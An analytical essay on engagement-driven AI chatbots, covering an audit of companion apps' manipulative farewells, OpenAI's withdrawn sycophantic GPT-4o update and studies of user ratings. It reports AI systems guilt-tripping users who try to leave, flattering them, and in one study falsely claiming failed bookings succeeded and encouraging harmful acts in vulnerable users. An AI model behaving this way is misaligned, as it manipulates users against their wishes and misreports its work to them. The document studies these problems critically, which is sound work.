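Some of these judgments are open to dispute. Many people would find "You're leaving already?" friendly if a host said it at the front door. The researchers also talked to popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and a user who has chosen a jealous vampire may be disappointed if it says a polite goodnight.

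The audit also can't show why the apps respond this way. Chai had published a method for rewarding replies that keep people writing, yet it had the lowest rate of the five. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from training for engagement, from instructions that developers give the model, or from an unplanned side effect of training.

Flourish is the most informative comparison. It is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as profit, and at the time it had neither ads nor paid extras. Unlike the other apps, it avoided clingy farewells, as we would expect if revenue biases what firms count as good for users. However, Flourish is a single app and differs from the others in purpose as well as revenue, so its designers might have avoided such replies under any business model. Its example still means that firms can't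 defend clingy farewells as an unavoidable product of the technology.

### What happens when people try to leave

The researchers then tested whether these replies keep people talking. In an experiment, 1,161 American adults each talked for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and then had to send a farewell. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit, chosen at random. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

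| Tactic | Jessie's reply, in short | Messages sent after goodbye | Seconds spent after goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Take care, have a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 |
| Implied emotional harm | Please don't leave, I need you | 0.93 | 42 |
| Leaving too soon | You're leaving already? | 0.98 | 43 |
| Pressure to respond | I didn't even get an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
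| Fear of missing out | One more thing before you go | 3.60 | 98 |

All five messages kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The abstract reports an increase of up to 14 times, which sounds larger than it is because hardly anyone wrote again after the neutral goodbye. With the strongest tactic, people sent about three more messages and stayed about 82 seconds longer. Their messages averaged about five words each, in line with "Sure what is it?", the typical response when the chatbot hinted at something more.

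Participants also rated how they had felt when Jessie replied. Curiosity helped explain why the hint worked. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after each of the five tactics, but not why they stayed longer. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect of any tactic on any measure of engagement.

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing. In 75.4% of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many were polite. One participant offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST" just after the chatbot described grabbing their arm. Others were annoyed or alarmed, and one asked, "Are you threatening me?"

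Engagement rises when a person types "I'm leaving now", because that is another message, and when they argue with the chatbot for a minute, because that is another minute in the app. Under Chai's simplest rule, a chatbot reply that provoked either response would count as good, and the reward model would learn to score similar replies higher.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' example, a party host cannot tell from an empty bowl whether a guest would like more chips. The firm behind a companion app has better information, because the user has just said they want to stop. If it counts the next minute of use as evidence of what the user wants, it is choosing an inference from behaviour over an explicit statement to the contrary.

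The experiment's results may not apply to someone attached to a companion they have known for a year, because the participants were paid survey-takers who had to send the farewell, and many probably wanted to finish the task. The findings on curiosity and enjoyment are also weaker than those on messages and time, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the participants' feelings. Curiosity isn't bad for people in itself, and someone who stays for 82 seconds to hear one more thing loses very little unless it happens every night at bedtime.

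A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared conversations of 5 and 15 minutes. The hint of something more worked equally well after both, so its effect does not seem to depend on a relationship with the chatbot.

### Whether the tactics drive users away

A firm might have a selfish reason to avoid these tactics, because people may quit an app that annoys them. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange on a fictional companion app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it. A neutral farewell scored 46.

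| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 13% | 74 |
| Implied emotional harm | 21% | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | 20% | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 34% | 48 |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | 43 |

The first three scores are clearly higher than the neutral farewell's, and those tactics also made people more likely to say they would criticise the app to others. The last two scores are not significantly different from the neutral farewell's. A firm that cares about long-term retention therefore has reason to remove its most aggressive replies, which users notice and resent, but not the hint of something more, which held people longest and annoyed them least. However, the scores measure what people said they intended to do after reading one invented exchange, and none of these people had an account to cancel.

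The two columns also suggest that firms did not carefully design these farewells to maximise retention. If they had, we would expect the hint to dominate and restraint to be rare, but the audit found the two at similar rates. The models seem more likely to have picked up this mix from fiction and role-play, or from training that rewarded any further message. That would be evidence against firms having knowingly traded users' well-being for retention when the replies first appeared. But a firm that has since read the audit and left the replies in place can no longer claim not to know about them.

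### Companions and loneliness

The main argument for companion apps is that they relieve loneliness, and there is experimental evidence for it. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), also led by De Freitas, found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. In one of the studies, participants who talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day felt less lonely over a week. Much of the benefit came from feeling heard.

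For some people the benefit may be much greater. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and about 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. A survey of current users cannot show that Replika was the cause, and it leaves out people who quit because the app had made things worse. But critics who want firms to listen to what users say about their own lives should take these reports seriously too.

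The week-long experiment shows that a companion chatbot can relieve loneliness for a while. But researchers built that chatbot and were not selling subscriptions, so the experiment does not show what happens when a company adjusts one to retain users. In a longer study, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. After 21 days, they found no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships.

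The longest of these studies, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It measured how intensively people used chatbots, whether they did so for companionship, and how much they confided in them. People who scored high on these measures at the start tended to score high a year later, and those who still scored high reported slightly lower well-being.

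The link was very small. For each measure, a person who started one standard deviation above average had a predicted well-being score 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower at the end, through continued use. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues found that leaving Facebook for four weeks raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. Early use had no significant association with later well-being apart from this indirect path.

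Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the association to time with other people. Those who used chatbots more at the follow-up spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. This fits the idea that chatbots displace human company, but the study cannot establish the order of events because it measured all three in the same follow-up survey. Someone who became depressed during the year might have withdrawn from friends and then turned to a chatbot. The subtitle's claim that companionship "predicts lower well-being through lower human interaction" is easy to read as a stronger causal claim than the data allow.

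Dropout is another problem. Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not return, many of them because they had left the survey platform. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for such differences but could not adjust for those they had not measured.

About a quarter of the participants who returned to the study a year later had stopped using the chatbots. Each standard deviation increase in how intensively people used them at the start nearly doubled the odds that they were still using them, but people whose main purpose was companionship were no more likely to stay than others. A high retention rate among these users is therefore better evidence that the app had become a large part of daily life than that it was serving as a companion.

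The findings of the short experiments and the year-long study could both be correct. A lonely person might talk to a chatbot, feel better, and so not phone a friend. If this happened often, the person would feel better after each conversation but be no better off after a year. Nobody has tested this properly. A proper trial would assign people to use a commercial companion for many months and track their friendships as well as their mood.

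People may also keep using a chatbot because they have nothing better. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. The interviewees described both help and dependency, and several had turned to a chatbot because they could not afford therapy. Their continued use shows that the chatbot was better than no support, which is a lower standard than most companion apps advertise.

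### How executives describe the benefit

Executives tend to describe the benefit of companion chatbots as meeting a need. Noam Shazeer, a co-founder of Character.AI, said on a podcast that the technology would be very helpful to many people who are lonely or depressed. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded Replika, warned in a TED talk against designing companions to maximise engagement and argued that they should aim at human flourishing instead. But De Freitas and colleagues judged 31% of Replika's farewells manipulative, so even a founder who recognises the conflict of interest may run a product that shows signs of it.

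Mark Zuckerberg gave the best-known version of the argument in an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the average American has fewer than three friends and wants more, perhaps 15. He did not expect AI to replace in-person friendships, which he considered better in many ways, but he said many people lack the connection they want.

People who want more friends want several things, such as someone who listens, someone who will help them move house, and someone who chose them over other people. The loneliness experiments suggest that a chatbot can provide the first of these, but it cannot provide the other two. Zhang and colleagues tried to find out whether using a chatbot makes people less likely to look for those two. Zuckerberg's figures show unmet demand for friendship, and from this he inferred demand for a product that meets part of it.

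In the same interview, Zuckerberg said that people are smart and know what is valuable in their lives, and that when a designer thinks a use is bad but the user finds it valuable, the user is usually right. This is a fair objection to paternalism, and it appeals to what users think as well as what they do. A firm that followed it consistently would have to accept a user's goodbye as final. But Zuckerberg also said that people use things that are valuable to them, which treats use as proof of value. In the farewell experiment, however, people kept using a chatbot after saying they wanted to stop.

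His account of social benefit had also changed since 2018. The research Facebook relied on then was about hearing from close friends, and it gave no reason to expect the same benefit from software. By 2025 Meta had its own AI characters to offer. The change had some basis in new evidence, including the early loneliness experiments, but it again favoured what the company was building.

### The FTC's inquiry

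In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots work (FTC, 2025). The agency was particularly concerned with children, and the first item on its published list was how the companies "monetize user engagement". The resolution authorising the study also covers how they measure, test and monitor negative effects before and after a product's release.

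The answers could show whether a company measures harm to users as carefully as it measures usage, and whether a team ever found that a feature hurt people but kept it because it raised retention.

The FTC does not appear to have published any findings from its study yet. The study has no specific law enforcement purpose, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that such studies often take years to produce a public report. A separate FTC investigation of AI companies became public in September 2026. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, links it to systems that went beyond their users' instructions, for example by trying to hack outside websites.

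Lawsuits have not supplied the missing evidence either. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had used Character.ai, died by suicide. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, as Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* reports, and promised new safety features for users under 18. Because of the settlement, no jury in that case will hear how Character Technologies weighed engagement against harm, the kind of evidence juries have heard about Meta.

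Even a full report from the FTC would leave out much of the market. The agency sent an order to the company that owns Character.ai, but not to the makers of PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika and Chai, the other four apps that gave manipulative farewells in the audit.

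## OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI sold ChatGPT as a general assistant, not a companion. ChatGPT did not yet carry advertising, and its consumer income came from subscriptions, so an extra hour of conversation earned nothing. But daily users were more likely to subscribe, and they added to the growth that investors wanted to see.

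### From launch to rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It spent the weekend watching how people used the new version and what they thought of it. Late on Sunday, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, to reduce the sycophancy quickly. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

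Users had noticed at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes one who asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Flattery was the milder problem. OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

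OpenAI said that the version it restored, from late March, was more balanced. But that version was also sycophantic, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot annoyingly sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not restore an earlier version because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

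### How a new signal can reverse a preference

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for model behavior), and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight that determines how much it counts.

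The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It has not published how much weight each signal carried.

Suppose a woman plans to spend her savings on opening a café and asks ChatGPT what it thinks. One possible reply calls the plan inspired, and another warns that rent would take most of the café's revenue. Each reply has a score out of 10 on the primary signal and another on the thumbs signal. The last three columns show the combined score as the thumbs signal is given more weight.

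| Reply | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Thumbs at 0% | Thumbs at 30% | Thumbs at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 5 | 9 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| Warning about the rent | 8 | 4 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 6.4 |

The primary signal always scores the warning three points higher than the praise, and nobody has told the model to flatter anyone. But once the thumbs signal has more than 37.5% of the weight, the praise gets the higher combined score, and training makes praise more common.

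OpenAI also wrote that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually. Suppose that two new signals each had 20% of the weight and both scored the replies as the thumbs signal does. With only one of them added, the warning would still score higher than the praise, by 7.2 to 5.8. With both added, the praise would score higher, and a team that tested the signals separately would not have detected the reversal.

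OpenAI noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret. The woman in the example presses the button a minute after reading the reply, long before she has signed a lease, so she can rate how the advice felt but not how it turned out.

### The decision to launch

OpenAI tested each new version with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions, and with safety evaluations that mostly covered malicious use. Specialist staff also talked to each version at length, which they called a "vibe check", and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test.

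The April version generally did well on the offline evaluations, and the A/B testers seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that it was one of a handful of finalists and that staff called it HH. Four employees told them that users in the A/B test preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back daily. In its own account, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure but doesn't mention return visits when explaining this launch.

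The doubts came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. One member said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in exaggerated language. According to three employees, the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI described a vaguer warning in its post, writing that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Both accounts can be accurate if the Slack discussion never reached the formal review, but then the people who decided had less information than their colleagues.

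OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back a version with good results because a few experts had a bad feeling about it. It released the version "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and has since said this was the wrong call.

OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy, so the written standard was not at fault. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from those OpenAI intended. In deciding to release the update, OpenAI in practice judged benefit by whether people approved of the replies and came back.

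The A/B test was also a poor check on the training because OpenAI used thumbs ratings, among other measures, both to train the new version and to evaluate it. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to win it again in a test, regardless of how good its advice is. The specialists' judgment was independent of those ratings, but it was not quantified.

OpenAI could have had a measure of sycophancy. Its researchers were already studying how models mirror users and how people come to rely on them emotionally, but none of this work had become part of the launch process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI had been quicker to measure use than sycophancy. In early 2023 Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, helped bring in an audience measurement firm to track how often people used it each hour, day, week and month. He recalls that researchers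 found this controversial and asked why it would matter whether people used ChatGPT. By April 2025 the rate at which people returned had become an important measure for the product team.

OpenAI had tracked return visits for about two years but had no launch test for flattery. This fits the idea that revenue influences what a firm measures, but it doesn't amount to a knowing trade-off in April. The decision-makers had to weigh an imprecise warning against apparently happy users, and they began to withdraw the update three days after completing it.

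### Long-term satisfaction as the new aim

OpenAI published its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that week. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction instead.

Satisfaction over time is a better standard, because six months after opening the café, its owner would know how useful the warning about the rent had been. But lasting satisfaction can still rest on a mistake. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a corporate recruiter who was told by ChatGPT that he had invented a formula capable of breaking the internet. Someone in his position may be highly satisfied until another person checks the mathematics. OpenAI also doesn't explain in the post how it would measure satisfaction over months. The cheapest way is to count who renews, which is a measure of retention.

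In its second post, OpenAI wrote that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly, which rejects the idea that users' approval is enough to judge an update. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, and that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

Altman set a similar standard in a post that August. He wrote that OpenAI would be proud of what it had made if people were getting good advice and their life satisfaction was increasing over years, in a passage quoted in Storyboard18's *AI dangers*. It would be bad, he wrote, if people thought they felt better after talking to ChatGPT but were drifting away from their longer-term well-being. He left the definition of well-being to users by adding "however they define it", as quoted in Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy*. This comes close to what Harris and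 the Time Well Spent campaign had asked for.

OpenAI spokeswoman Hannah Wong nevertheless told the New York Times that the company tracks return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. OpenAI already had reason to be cautious about this measure. In its study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although this may be because lonely or distressed people use it more.

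### Daily users on the dashboard

OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' preferences before it added the thumbs signal in April. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that an internal shift towards user feedback had helped make the model sycophantic and had also raised the number of people who used ChatGPT each day. Someone who worked on the model told them the increase was not just a statistically significant bump "but like a 'wow' bump".

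The longer text of their Wall Street Journal report, which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, explains the method. ChatGPT showed people two replies side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI used their choices in training. Staff called this LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily this way hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning. They did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Managers used dashboards to show how much GPT-4o had increased the number of daily users, and praised the increase at staff meetings. Some employees warned that relying too much on users' choices could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates because the model was so popular.

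These warnings make the April launch look less like an accident. But they were about the training method in general, and it isn't clear that anyone repeated them to the people who approved HH.

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't show how often ChatGPT caused the crisis and how often someone already unwell happened to be using it. OpenAI has said that it is still unsettled how far AI causes such crises. It also says that it changed its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence, consulted mental health experts, and rerouted some conversations to safer models.

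In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Outside experts found the new model safer. But in October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In December Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals".

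On Lange's account, relying on a flawed satisfaction metric can become disloyal once the developer knows about the flaw. OpenAI has known since May 2025, when it said so publicly, that users' feedback can favour agreeable replies. Whether the December instruction was disloyal depends on how well the company corrected for that bias. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review, several safety systems and extensive testing. If those checks were strong enough to override the feedback, using more feedback could improve ChatGPT without making it flatter people, but the press reports don't establish whether they were.

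### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning, and users immediately protested. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who said, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) analysed 150 posts in Japanese and English from August 8 and 9, many of which described the model as a trusted partner or a boyfriend. Other people had lost a tool they relied on for work, and *‘We Hear You’* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some cancelled their subscriptions.

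Altman promised on August 8 that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o, according to a user's *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*. He called the sudden removal a mistake. At first subscribers had to switch on a setting for older models, but on August 12 he announced that GPT-4o would again appear by default in every paying user's menu. VentureBeat reported that he pledged to give "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

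Free users did not get GPT-4o back. OpenAI may have wanted to limit computing costs, or to respect people who had built their work around the model. But a $20 subscription does nothing to protect someone prone to delusions, so access to GPT-4o was more closely related to users' income than to their risk.

The protest complicates the case against the model. In the experiments on companion chatbots, people kept typing after they had said they wanted to leave, whereas GPT-4o's defenders said, at length and apparently after some thought, that it had been good for them. In a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report, republished by To Vima, one man said the model had talked him out of suicide and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. A firm that takes users' considered opinions seriously has to take such statements into account whether or not they favour its product. These statements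 are weaker evidence than usual, though, because GPT-4o constantly told people that their judgment was excellent.

In October, Altman said that some users really loved the model, while it was causing others harm "that they really didn't want". A single default could not serve both groups, and a count of daily users includes both without distinguishing between them.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said it was doing so because newer models now offered the warmth people had missed and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure is a poor measure of how many would have wanted it, since only subscribers had access and they had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat. At ChatGPT's size, 0.1% could also mean hundreds of thousands of people.

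OpenAI gave its staff another reason, which it left out of the announcement. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that the company had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm and wanted to move people to safer alternatives. By then a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered breakdowns, including at least one who had killed another person. The plaintiffs' lawyers say the lawsuits forced OpenAI to act.

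GPT-4o had brought OpenAI large gains in daily users, so its removal is some evidence that the company would give up engagement for safety. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had removed the model while most people still used it. OpenAI first tried to remove it in August 2025, when it was more widely used, but partly reversed the decision within a week. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the model remained available to outside developers, who pay for access and can build it into their own products.

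### Would a developer without revenue have made the same model?

Good evidence supports Lange's point that sycophancy can arise without a commercial motive. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts that Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several companies' assistants, and found that people comparing replies tend to prefer those that match their own views.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes a model more sycophantic. In their idealised version of training, each reply's probability changes in proportion to

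e^(β × reward),

where β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Agreement with a user's false belief becomes more common exactly when this quantity is larger, on average, for replies that agree than for replies that correct the user.

Suppose a model endorses a mistake 20% of the time before this training, and agreeing replies score one point higher than corrections. After training, the model endorses the mistake 40% of the time with β at 1, and 65% with β at 2. If corrections score the extra point instead, training with β at 1 reduces the 20% to about 8%. A model that is reliable on the subject and endorses the mistake only 1% of the time beforehand will do so less than 3% of the time after training with β at 1 that rewards agreement. Flattery should therefore increase most where the model's answers were mixed before training, which probably includes much of its advice about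 cafés and relationships.

Their experiments showed that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common. The mathematics does not include revenue, and sycophancy has also grown in OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that earns nothing from return visits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled when the developers trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

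OLMo 3 is an imperfect control because a nonprofit's model can pick up sycophancy that began in a commercial product. Other language models wrote the replies in those pairs, and a GPT model judged some of them. When the researchers trained 15 further models on replies from different pairs of "teacher" models, the new models' sycophancy closely followed the difference between their teachers.

The technical explanation accounts well for a flaw that ran through GPT-4o's versions, but less well for OpenAI's choice of HH. Even if every candidate version flattered people to some extent, choosing the one that users preferred and returned to daily would tend to favour the most flattering. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its level before training. Applying it lowers the score on the reward the developer was maximising,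 which here means less approval from users, so revenue gives the developer a reason to be reluctant.

Developers can also want popularity for reasons other than revenue. In his December memo, Altman connected user signals with reaching the top of the LM Arena leaderboard, which a university laboratory might want as much as a company. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points to haste, citing a Financial Times report from two weeks before the update that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing. Such haste could come from competition for prestige as well as for customers.

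Several kinds of evidence could separate a commercial cause from a technical one.

| Evidence | What a technical cause predicts | What a commercial cause predicts | What has come out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy at developers with different income, using the same training methods | Similar levels | Less where return visits earn nothing | OLMo 3 also became more sycophantic, but learned from other models |
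| Records of how staff chose the weight on user feedback | Accuracy and helpfulness scores decided it | Return rates decided it | OpenAI has not published them |
| Many launches where user metrics and expert judgment disagreed | Mistakes in both directions | Mistakes mostly in favour of more use | The April launch, a mistake in favour of more use |
| Conduct after the flaw became known | The fix stays, even if use suffers | The fix weakens when growth slows | GPT-5 was less agreeable, then growth goals and user signals regained priority |

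The last row has the most evidence behind it, but that evidence is mixed. In August, OpenAI released a less flattering model although it knew how popular the old one was. A firm that cared only about daily users would not have done that. But within two months, OpenAI was treating the new model's failure to connect with people as an emergency. "Connecting" might have meant fixing a cold or preachy manner that helped nobody, or restoring some of the validation that had brought people back, and either change would increase the number of daily users.

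OpenAI could settle much of this by training several versions of a model with different weights on user feedback, giving them to randomly chosen users, and comparing return visits with an independent assessment of the advice. If people returned most to the version that gave the best advice, OpenAI's commercial interest and its users' interests would coincide on this point. If return visits kept rising as the advice got worse, the gap between the weight that brought the most return visits and the weight that gave the best advice would show how much OpenAI stood to gain from flattery. The company's promise of May 2025 also allows a simpler check, which is to count the versions it has since held back over their behaviour even though users preferred them in A/B tests.

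## Do users' ratings track their well-being?

Since 2025, several teams have given people more or less flattering chatbots and compared how people rate them with how people fare. Researchers outside OpenAI can run such experiments even though they cannot change how much weight its training gives to users' feedback. Others have studied ratings and usage in commercial products. Both kinds of study test the assumption, behind much AI training, that a chatbot is good for people if they approve of it or keep coming back.

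### Advice about a quarrel

Flattery can be especially harmful when someone wants an outside opinion, as people often do after a quarrel. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong despite hearing only the poster's side, which makes their verdicts more convincing. Eleven language models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, cleared the poster in 51% of cases on average.

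The team then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people read about one of four such disputes, imagined being the poster, and saw a chatbot reply that either backed or blamed the poster. In the second, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their conduct either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Participants in both experiments then rated how right they had been and whether they should apologise, make amends or change something about themselves.

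| Flattering chatbot compared with critical one | Imagined dispute | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the replies' quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Stated likelihood of using the chatbot again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

People therefore gave better ratings to the chatbot that left them less willing to make up after a quarrel. They described this flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one, which suggests they didn't notice the flattery. The flattering chatbot's replies also mentioned the other person less often, which may be part of why people felt less need to apologise.

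Neither experiment included a neutral chatbot, which is their main weakness. The critical version of GPT-4o had instructions to condemn the user whatever the facts, so the gap in willingness to apologise could exist because flattery lowered it, criticism raised it, or both. A chatbot that asked questions and held back its verdict might have scored better than either. In the second experiment, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, and someone whose flatmate had bullied them may be better off not apologising. The researchers also measured intentions minutes after the conversation and did not check whether anyone later made amends.

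Flattery raised ratings modestly, by about half a point on a seven-point scale in the second experiment. This implies that people still gave roughly 5 out of 7 to a chatbot that had called their conduct unacceptable. A developer whose chatbot stopped flattering users would probably lose some approval, but far from all of it.

### What Claude's users approved of

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar pattern in everyday use. The team, led by researchers at Anthropic, used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They were looking for three ways in which a conversation might weaken a person's own judgment:

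- It could distort the user's beliefs, for example if Claude confirmed that the user's colleagues were spying on them.
- It could replace the user's moral judgment, for example if the user asked whether a partner was a bad person and accepted the verdict.
- It could replace the user's own decisions, for example if Claude wrote a break-up message that the user sent unchanged.

Sharma and colleagues call this "disempowerment potential", because a transcript rarely shows what the user believed or did afterwards. The most common severe kind, distortion of beliefs, occurred in only 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have 76,000 such cases a day. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

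The team analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down over the previous year. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a thumbs-up more often than average.

Some transcripts also contained signs that harm had occurred, and their ratings depended on the type of harm. When users had acted or made moral judgments against their own values, approval was well below average. These users often expressed regret; some who had sent messages written by Claude said "it wasn't me". When users had adopted a false belief, approval was above average, and most of them still held the belief. Developers can therefore use thumbs-down ratings to find harm that users have noticed, but users who have been persuaded of something false have no reason to give one.

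The study can't show that people prefer to have their judgment weakened. Someone who asks for help wording a difficult message and gets a good one has good reason to rate the conversation highly, and may be better off for it. Only some users leave ratings, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated more cautious replies. The classification is also approximate. Over 95% of the model's labels were within one level of a human's, but there were only four levels, from "none" to "severe", so a label of "mild" would be within one level of three of the four.

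Anthropic was studying its own product, though the results were unfavourable to it. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training in place of human raters. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, yet it sometimes gave higher scores to replies with more potential to weaken the user's judgment. A developer can therefore pass on the bias in people's ratings without using any ratings from its customers.

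### Training a model on approval alone

Several months before OpenAI's April 2025 update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed what could happen if a developer trained directly on this kind of approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users and produced the ratings. The team repeated the training after each round of conversations until the ratings stopped improving.

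The model had been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the settings, but within a few rounds it learned harmful ways of earning approval. When a tool for booking flights failed, the simulated users couldn't see the error and gave lower ratings to replies that mentioned it. The model began to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the user wanted to travel. It also encouraged drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement, and agreed with extreme political opinions.

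In these first tests, every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. The team therefore repeated the test in a therapy-like setting where most users rewarded sound advice and a minority rewarded encouragement of their worst impulses. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from hints in their background that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It encouraged them to do harmful things while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

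To see why training can produce this result, suppose 100 people tell a chatbot they are tempted to start drinking again. Ninety-eight of them will reward honest advice, and two will reward encouragement to drink.

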